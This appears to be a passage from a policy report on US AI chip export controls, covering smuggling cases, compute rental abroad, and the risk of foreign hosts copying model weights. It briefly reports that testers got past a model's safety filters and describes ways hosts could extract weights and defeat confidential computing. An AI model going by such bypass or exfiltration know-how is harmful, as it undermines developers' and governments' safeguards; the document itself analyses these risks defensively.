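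The "no sell" decision was sensible, because a seller doesn't need proof of a crime to refuse an order. But it came only after the government had asked for records, and by then Megaspeed had probably imported most of the $4.6 billion worth of hardware. The official statement doesn't give Nvidia's reasons.

Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. According to Public Trust Tracker, the staff declined a meeting and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Stanciuc (2026) links the pause to the lawyer's message in her headline, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry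 After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a more ordinary reason, that prosecutors asked the department to pause. This fits the official account better, and the order of events alone doesn't show that the lawyer's message had any effect.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The department says it has enforced its rules aggressively. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance".

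### Sophgo and TSMC

A chip foundry faces a different vetting problem, because it makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know what the finished product will be. Since 2020, US rules have barred the largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made.

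TSMC alerted the US government. Reuters reported that the silicon matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these pieces and that Huawei had all of them. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors uses two, so that would be enough for a million processors. This is about seven times CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024, though each 910C is somewhat less powerful than an H100.

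List screening could not have caught this, because Sophgo was not yet on the list. TSMC's other protection was a red flag that BIS had introduced in 2023 for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS explained why this was inadequate:

- Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors still exceed the performance limits.
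- A designer can order a chip just below the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product.
- The foundry's contract may forbid it to study the design file, which may not settle the question anyway.

The foundry rule reversed the burden of proof. It presumes that any logic chip made with a process of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry therefore needs a licence unless BIS has approved the chip's designer, the designer meets set criteria, or the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

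A foundry always knows which process it has used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company, so it no longer has to rely on the designer's account of the chip's performance. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule removed some exceptions for designers that are based, or have a parent company, in countries where importing advanced chips requires a licence.

The method also burdens honest designers. A start-up with an ordinary advanced chip may have to win approval or change its packaging company before a foundry will deal with it. The method is also hard to apply to resellers, because no measurement of a server can show what its buyer intends to do with it. A seller can still put some of the burden of proof on the buyer by refusing to ship until the buyer proves that it has somewhere to run the servers.

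### How many diverters would a good test find?

Suppose that a chip maker has 1,000 resellers, of whom 20 are diverters. It puts all of them through a screening test that catches 80 per cent of diverters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest companies. (The figures are illustrative, and nobody has published real ones.) The results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverters | 16 | 4 | 20 |
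| Honest resellers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The test is fairly accurate, yet only 16 of the 65 flagged companies, about 25 per cent, are diverters. Honest resellers so outnumber diverters that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A maker that dropped every flagged company would lose 49 honest resellers along with the 16 diverters.

The maker would do better to treat the flag as a reason to look harder. If a second, independent test were equally accurate, it would flag about 13 of the 16 diverters and two or three of the 49 honest companies. Roughly 84 per cent of the companies that failed both tests would be diverters. But the maker would also clear another three diverters, bringing the number missed to about seven. It could miss fewer by visiting all 65 flagged companies, a small job compared with the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal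 2025.

The four diverters that passed the first test are a harder problem, because they make up only 0.4 per cent of the 935 cleared companies and checking every cleared company again would be wasteful. They may also be the best prepared and place the largest orders. The maker would do better to watch what cleared companies buy and repeat the checks when a reseller's orders grow much faster than its data centres or customer base.

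Diverters can also adapt, for example by buying an older company once they know that a maker checks a company's age. If this cut the test's detection rate to 40 per cent, it would find eight diverters and still raise 49 false alarms, so only 14 per cent of its flags would be right. A seller should therefore rely most on checks that are hard to defeat, such as proof of power supply, and keep some of its questions unpredictable.

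### Do sellers gain from finding diverters?

A seller that finds a diverter loses a customer. Suppose that one of the 65 flagged resellers orders $10 million worth of servers, on which the seller would earn $5 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction, or $20 million. With a 25 per cent chance that the reseller is a diverter, the expected fine is

$$\frac{16}{65} \times \$20\text{ million} \approx \$4.9\text{ million}$$

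which is slightly less than the profit. This assumes that the authorities detect every diversion and always impose the maximum. If they caught one case in ten, the expected fine would be about $0.5 million. On these figures, a company that cared only about money would ignore the flag and ship the goods.

Other penalties are more serious than fines. Wilful violations can send the people involved to prison, and a ban on receiving American goods nearly put ZTE out of business. The threat of such a ban would be less credible against Nvidia, because the American AI industry depends on its chips. Fines for large sellers can still be substantial. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the Sophgo chips. At twice the transaction value, that would imply sales of at least $500 million.

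The knowledge standard is meant to stop sellers from profiting by not asking about their buyers. The law firm Hughes Hubbard read the 2025 guidance as preparation for more cases based on a "high probability" of diversion, without proof that the seller knew of it. Each published red flag makes it harder for a seller to argue that it noticed nothing unusual.

Some of Nvidia's defenders say it could not have known that customers were reselling its chips. Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, replies that the law required the company to ask questions, verify the answers and refuse suspicious deals. His headline overstates the duty, since the rules don't make a seller responsible for everything an apparently honest buyer does later. But the defenders' position is weaker than his, because a large seller can investigate a buyer's ownership, premises and power supply.

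US officials reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence in October 2026 (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Treasury Secretary Bessent later questioned whether Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to shell companies and said the company was itself responsible (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs*). Senator Elizabeth Warren had already asked Nvidia about its compliance and the accuracy of its public statements in a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

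Nvidia said that its compliance team had looked into Megaspeed, its staff had visited the sites and the business was lawful. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Queried by Sen. Warren Over Export Control Compliance* (2026) reports that Huang had said more generally that he saw no evidence of chips being diverted to China. That claim became untenable once Hsu had pleaded guilty in the Houston case, and Huang himself told the Senate in December that some restricted chips do reach China.

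Nvidia has since changed how it supervises exports, setting up a board-level committee on national security and export controls in November (Prickett, 2026, *Nvidia clamps down on export rules*). It is also hiring its first chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia's compliance changes came too late, interview guest says*). A compliance specialist interviewed there thought the changes had come too late and wanted more resources for tracing where exported chips go.

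Direct access to the board should help compliance staff resist pressure from sales managers. But it is only a partial solution, because prosecutors allege that two Super Micro insiders worked to lift compliance holds on shipments, and one of them was a director. Nvidia could also delay sales bonuses until a customer's servers have been running at the declared site for some months, which would give sales staff a reason to care where the servers go.

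Rewards for informants would work even when a company's managers prefer not to know. Large schemes involve many people, from warehouse workers to bookkeepers, any of whom may be willing to talk. An anonymous tip exposed Karni's order for spark gaps before the first shipment. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from April 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, or $2 million to $6 million on a $20 million fine. That is far more than most employees could expect to earn by staying silent.

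A share of the fine is worth nothing if the smuggler has no assets, as with Hao Global, so BIS would need a fund to pay for tips about front companies. Informants also need to believe that officials will act on their tips. According to CBS News, some Commerce Department investigators took their chip-smuggling cases to the FBI because the cases were not progressing inside the department.

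## Can renting computing power abroad get around chip controls?

Until November 2026, renting computing power abroad could get around chip controls, usually without breaking any law. A data-centre operator in Malaysia could pass all of a seller's checks, keep its chips where it had promised and rent them to a Chinese company that the seller would have had to refuse to supply.

### How remote training works

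A Chinese company leases computing power in a data centre abroad and sends its training data there, either over the internet or on hard drives. Its engineers can run the training from China and then download the model's weights, while the chips stay in the data centre for the next customer. The company needs the restricted chips only for training. As w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* points out, it can run the finished model at home on Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

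In January 2009 BIS advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The main exception, which BIS warned of in May 2025, was that a supplier could need a licence if it knew the customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

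In Malaysia, a Chinese-owned data centre needed a licence to import advanced chips, but a Malaysian-owned one could import them without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

Renting is also fairly cheap. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $17.5 million a year. Smuggling in 1,000 chips at the price in Kondi's data would cost $30.4 million, not counting electricity and a building. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

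### What Chinese companies have rented

Most of the evidence comes from newspaper investigations, and no court has tested the numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. The Journal found no apparent breach of the law, according to Asia Times. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

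INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used 32 racks of Blackwell chips run by a company in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the arrangement as legal and notes that INF Tech was not on the Entity List. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports a $1.2 billion deal between the Chinese internet company Tencent and a Japanese cloud provider. The largest reported arrangement is a plan by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to use about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder.

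A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, or roughly 2.3 times that of an H100, which allows a comparison:

| Renter | Location | Reported chips | Rough equivalent in H100s | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 300 servers | 2,400, if each held eight H100s | No apparent breach |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,200 | Reported as legal |
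| Tencent | Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 | Reported as a rental, with no alleged breach |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s (planned) | 82,000 | Reported as a way to work within the rules |
| Alibaba | Malaysia | Not public | – | Disputed |

The Tencent and ByteDance deals together would supply as much computing power as 116,000 H100s. CNAS's median estimate for smuggling in 2024 was 140,000 chips of all kinds, so renting could matter about as much as smuggling. But ByteDance may not have received everything it planned. Its operator, Aolani, said at the time that it was running hardware worth about $100 million, 4 per cent of the plan's cost.

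Alibaba's case is disputed because it involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). In late November, BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies on the Entity List. One of the five, Apex, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Running chips for Alibaba in Johor is a very different allegation from shipping them to China, but a listing for a "significant risk" of diversion to unauthorised users or uses could be based on either.

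Washington had already blacklisted some of the renters. Earlier work by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) found that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to A100s through third parties. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* argues that such workarounds raise doubts about whether the United States can enforce its controls in the long term. Carnegie counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services.

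### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's new rule, § 744.24 of the EAR, controls chips according to how a data centre will use them, without redefining renting as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre in any foreign country will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 state.

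BIS and Morrison Foerster describe several further provisions:

- **Linked data centres:** Sites count as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer across its own connected buildings.
- **Later changes of use:** If a data centre bought chips for other customers and later starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export.
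- **Existing services:** A data centre that was already supplying such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- **Recommender systems:** The rule exempts commercial systems that choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security.

BIS will review applications case by case. It still refuses licences by default for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get permission to rent chips in Malaysia than to own them there.

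American cloud companies also need a licence if they cross the threshold. Their exemption from the separate five-country requirement covers only where the chips are sent and does not let them rent large clusters to Chinese customers.

The rule also reopens the question of which earlier rentals were lawful. According to Morrison Foerster, it contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of past deployments. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a reasonable complaint, since BIS had told them that cloud computing was outside its rules.

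### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}$$

or about 95 eight-chip servers. With B200s it is only 333 chips, and a fifth rack of 72 would exceed it. Every rental with a number in the table above is over the threshold, the smallest by a factor of about three.

A company can still do useful work with 760 H100s. If they run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At that rate the training would last

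$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{3 \times 10^{17}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

or roughly four years. The threshold therefore leaves room for small models and for adapting existing ones, but a developer couldn't train a competitive frontier model below it in any reasonable time.

It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. BIS's explanation refers in one place to supplying "an entity" and in another to supplying "companies". If an operator has 20 unrelated Chinese customers with 50 H100s each, they use 15.8 million TPP together, but none comes close to the threshold alone. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating these customers' computing from everyone else's, and to address the threshold and how use is added up in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

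### Could customers hide from the rule?

Splitting a contract is an obvious response. A company that rented 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators would take 7.9 million TPP from each, and none would know about the others. But training one model across all three would be slower, because the chips must exchange data constantly and connections between distant buildings are far slower than those inside one. Running small experiments or finished models is much easier to split up, so the rule is probably better at limiting frontier training than at limiting a company's total use of American chips.

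Shell customers are harder to deal with because a shell with no ownership link to China passes the ultimate-parent test on paper. BIS anticipated this by covering indirect as well as direct access, and services "for" a Chinese company as well as "to" one. That wording determines whether the arrangement needs a licence, but the operator still has to find out who is behind the shell.

Even an honest operator may know little about who uses its servers. It might lease a hall of them to a cloud company, which rents them to a reseller with its own customers. The operator can ask for the names of the final users and refuse to lease to companies that won't give them. Operators will find it easier to insist on this when chips are scarce than when they have empty halls to fill.

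A customer could also misdescribe its work. ByteDance, for example, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and trains large language models, and both can use the same chips. An operator that accepts the exemption for one has little assurance that the customer won't quickly switch to the other. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring customers who use the exemption to keep separate clusters and detailed usage records, though someone would still have to check them.

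### What the operator can see

The November rule requires operators to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which goes beyond the usual duty to look into red flags. Data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

An operator has some useful information for this:

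| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The registered owners and headquarters | Who a shell company is acting for |
| Payment | Money from an unexpected company or country | Where the payer got the money |
| Scale | Whether use here exceeds the threshold | What the customer rents elsewhere |
| Duration | Weeks of constant full load, which suggest training | Which model the customer is training, and for whom |

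The operator usually cannot see a customer's data or model, because customers encrypt their files and many rent whole machines to which the operator has no login. Banks and hospitals do not want the operator reading their records, and an AI developer's training methods are valuable trade secrets, so inspecting everyone's work would drive honest customers away.

The rule's threshold depends on capacity and customer identity, so an operator can apply most of it without reading customers' data. It knows how many chips each account has because it bills for them. Power use and network traffic can help distinguish training from serving a finished model to the public, since public use tends to rise and fall with the users' day. They are weaker evidence of whether the recommender exemption applies, because developers train recommender systems too.

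The US law firm Crowell expects that companies will need stronger customer verification and records of individual transactions (Wise, 2026, in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). These records would be most useful if operators kept them in a common format, because an investigator could then find a customer that had split its contracts among several operators, which no single operator can do.

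### Is renting easier to stop than smuggling?

Besides being able to cut off a suspicious renter at once, an operator has repeated chances to notice something wrong, because it deals with the customer for as long as the lease lasts. Suppose that each monthly review has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a shell customer (an illustrative figure). Over a year the chance is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72$$

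or 72 per cent. But a customer who needs the chips for only one month faces just one review, and has a 90 per cent chance of leaving with a trained model.

Large clusters make short rentals practical. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 15,000 B200s in Tencent's deal would take about 33 days to perform as many operations as training Llama 3.1 405B required. A customer with a cluster of that size could complete nearly three such runs within the 90 days that BIS has given existing services. The deadline is fair to operators who signed contracts under the old rules, but it will not stop training already under way.

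Renting also involves no shipment to the user that customs officers could inspect. The shipping papers for the chips are accurate, and a location check would find every chip in place. Investigators have to rely on contracts, bank records and the operator's logs, most of which are in another country. A complicit operator can alter the logs, much as the Shanghai staff at MKS kept a false set of books.

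A data centre is a large fixed investment, and its owner will want newer chips in a few years. The threat of "future export restrictions" therefore matters to an operator that plans to grow. It would do much less to deter one that intended to earn what it could from its current chips and then sell the building.

### Reactions in Malaysia and Washington

Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026). Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that investors had become more selective and that projects heavily dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may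 not happen", because some operators had reserved half of their planned electricity for Chinese clients. Others in the industry expected less damage at data centres with a broader range of customers.

Malaysia's government has mostly gone along with Washington. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). But he also asked the United States to explain how the rule treats data-centre services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). After the Megaspeed listings, Malaysia's investment agency advised operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. It is unclear what penalty an operator would face in Malaysia for ignoring this, because it is only advice and the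 country's own chip permit does not cover renting.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has set limits on this cooperation. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia accepted US conditions on American companies but would not agree to any that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He was talking about chips made in Malaysia, whereas § 744.24 concerns imported chips in data centres, so it remains unclear how far Malaysia would help enforce that section against a Chinese customer.

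The US House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced it, said that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" controls on physical exports. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that such a law would probably hinder adversaries, but warns that it would also hold back AI development in the United States.

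The bill would still add to the November rule. Because § 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company that can no longer rent a large cluster in Johor might look for one in Texas, though US authorities could at least subpoena the operator there.

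## Could a partner that hosts model weights pass them on?

A customer who rents computing power keeps whatever it computes, while a company that hosts a developer's finished model has the weights on its own machines and might copy them without moving any chips. How hard copying them would be depends on who controls the building, the software and the encryption keys.

### Where developers put their weights

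Leading developers let large cloud companies sell access to their models. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, describes copying a developer's model into accounts that Amazon staff operate. The developer cannot enter those accounts or read their logs. Microsoft's documentation describes a similar separation for the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud. This separation keeps customers' prompts private from the developer, but the developer must rely on the cloud company to notice if a copy of the model leaves its systems.

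Cloud companies run these services from data centres in many countries. In May 2025 OpenAI also announced a large cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate it. Any site that runs a model for users needs a working copy of the weights, so a local partner's guards and technicians may work within a few metres of that copy.

Some governments and companies want to run models in their own buildings. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In April Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models on their own premises, including on a system with no internet connection. It is hard to send weights over a network from an installation without an internet connection, but the developer also can't monitor it remotely.

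| Arrangement | Who runs the software | Who probably controls the keys | Who can touch the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company sells the model | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company's staff |
| Developer rents machines for its own service | Developer | Developer, perhaps through the cloud company's key system | Cloud company's staff |
| Foreign site with a local partner | The operator named in the contract | Operator or developer | Operator's and local partner's staff |
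| Sealed installation | Customer, within the supplier's limits | Supplier or customer | Customer's staff |

The column on keys is partly inference, because companies publish little about how they protect weights at particular sites.

Not every foreign customer needs a local copy of a model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted in January 2025 that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve customers well. Laws that keep data inside a country, classified networks and a shortage of electricity at home are better reasons to do so than distance alone. Kuala Lumpur is about 14,000 km from California, so a signal through optical fibre needs at least 140 milliseconds for the round trip, but a long answer from a model takes several seconds anyway.

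### ECCN 4E091

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the US control list. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, about 2.6 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B took. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS reasoned that even one diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to all the model's capabilities, and that further copying would be hard to stop.

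The rule treated hosts differently depending mainly on their nationality. A company headquartered in the United States or one of its 18 closest partners could receive weights without a licence anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if it met certain security conditions. Microsoft could therefore have stored a covered model in the UAE, whereas an Emirati company such as G42 would probably have been refused a licence. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained on chips subject to US controls.

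BIS's control did not cover open weights, lightly retrained versions of them, or any closed model less capable than the best open one. That last exclusion would have grown whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, published a stronger open model. BIS also placed no new limits on using a model over the internet, which it saw as a way for foreigners to benefit without holding the weights.

The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Kessler told his officials in May 2025 not to enforce any of the rule, and that the security conditions for weights would not have applied until January 2026. The entry for weights still stayed in the regulations until the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

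### Which controls remain?

No entry on the control list now names model weights. Closed American weights still fall under the EAR, so a host generally needs a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List or to an embargoed country such as Iran. It also needs one if it knows the recipient will use them for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in a country such as China. But it may well need no licence to send an unlisted commercial company in China the weights of a model trained on tens of thousands of H100s, even though it would need one to send that company a single H100.

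Under the EAR, sending technology or software abroad doesn't count as an export if it stays properly encrypted from sender to recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country or Russia. Knowingly handing over the key can require the same licence as handing over the file. So a developer could store encrypted weights in Malaysia as a backup fairly freely, but a host has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

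Theft of trade secrets is a crime under US law, and hosting contracts can forbid copying. The law and the contracts matter to Amazon or Microsoft, which have assets and managers within reach of American courts, but less to a foreign host whose own government wants the weights.

### Why Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026

The US government found a faster way to control models while ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a public rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could receive its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

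Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act**, the statute behind the EAR, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in countries such as China and Russia.

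The immediate worry was hacking. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly shown that users could get past Fable's safety filters. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

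Lawyers doubted that the legal grounds supported such a broad order. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had mostly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process the statute requires for emerging technologies, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability.

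Treating the use of a hosted model as an export was the hardest step to defend. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights. Companies had also read BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing to mean that such use was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS had not regarded potential access to technology as a release of it. Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through its responses, but the article finds the analogy with existing rules weak. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

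Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations, after his department evaluated "diversion risks". Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on Mythos and Fable, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

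Most of these objections would be weaker if Commerce used such a letter to stop a developer from placing weights with a foreign host. The weights would actually leave the country, and Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export-control law. A letter could block the transfer immediately, even though weights no longer have their own ECCN, but officials would have to know about the plan in time. Once the weights were in Abu Dhabi, a letter to the developer in San Francisco would not stop the host from copying them.

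BIS could instead write a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary control-list category for newly identified technologies, which would let all developers see which models it covered. Developers have less guidance now. The Center for American Progress argues that the June action turned the government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models into a licensing system in practice. The administration has not published that framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer would want to know this before building a sealed installation for an allied ministry.

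### Why the usual safeguards work badly

A site visit can confirm that the weights are present, but it can't rule out that a copy has left. Inspectors would learn more by checking, for example, who can obtain the keys and whether the machines have unexplained outgoing connections. They would also need activity logs that the host cannot edit, such as a copy the developer keeps elsewhere.

Licence conditions have a similar problem. A ban on resale gives the developer grounds to sue and may deter a host with a valuable business, but the developer cannot recall a copy once it has been passed on, just as the Swiss government could not recall the Khan network's designs. A cap on volume is meaningless for a file that can be copied. Location checks on chips would confirm that the approved servers were still in Abu Dhabi, but would not detect a copy of the model running in Shenzhen.

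Vetting the host beforehand matters more, because a single failure is enough. Suppose that ten companies each hold a copy and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking it (an illustrative figure). If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in three years is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

or 26 per cent. With three hosts it would be about 9 per cent. If the same ten companies held equal numbers of chips and one diverted all of its share, the other nine-tenths would stay where they were. With weights, the one leak gives away the whole model. Developers therefore have a good reason to use few hosts, even if each additional one looks trustworthy.

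A host also needs broader vetting than a chip buyer. Its owners may be honest, but its government may have the legal power to demand access to the building. Individual employees need vetting too, because Qiang Hu's group diverted goods while working for MKS, a reputable American company.

A diverted copy is useful only with chips to run it on, but it doesn't need many. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them, or two ordinary AI servers, could hold a model of 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) with some room left for working data. The 56 restricted chips that Kondi found in Chinese purchasing records would hold three copies if they were all H200s. Serving millions of users or training a successor would take far more chips. But a few copies might be enough for a military or intelligence agency, so small smuggled shipments would become more valuable once the weights had leaked.

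Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, but chip controls limit how widely someone can use a model and do little to stop small-scale use.

### Keeping the keys away from the host

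Encryption normally protects model weights while they are stored or sent over a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine while the processor works on it. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips support it, and Google and Nvidia announced in 2025 that they would use it for Gemini on customers' premises.

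A developer can combine confidential computing with a server that controls the keys:

1. The developer sends the host encrypted weights.
2. The host's machine produces a report on its hardware and software and signs it with the processor's secret key.
3. The developer's server compares the report with a list of approved configurations.
4. If they match, the server releases the decryption key to the protected part of that machine.

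If an administrator installed altered software, the machine would produce a different report and get no key. The developer could also stop releasing keys, which would make the host's encrypted copy useless once the machines restarted. The developer could then cut off the host much as it could cut off a renter, unless someone had already extracted the decrypted weights. An installation with no outside connection would need its key server in the customer's building, where the customer could tamper with it.

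Physical access is the main weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that can defeat this kind of protection on leading processors, using inexpensive equipment and physical access to the server. A host always has that access. Cameras, tamper-evident cases and the developer's own guards would help, but these are expensive, and some governments would not let foreign guards into their data centres.

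Two-person access means no employee can read or move the weights alone. It works well against a single thief or a stolen password. It would do little in a workplace like MKS Shanghai, where a sales manager had friends in purchasing and accounts. The second approval should therefore come from the developer, or at least from someone whose career doesn't depend on the host.

### Slowing the way out

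The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that stolen weights can go anywhere in the world "instantaneously", but large files take time to send, and a host's outgoing connection can be made deliberately slow. A model of 2 terabytes contains 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}}{10^{9}} = 16{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

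At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes a thousand times as long, about 185 days. A thief could finish the faster transfer overnight, but the slower one would give the developer about six months to notice unusual traffic. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the slower transfer to about 46 days.

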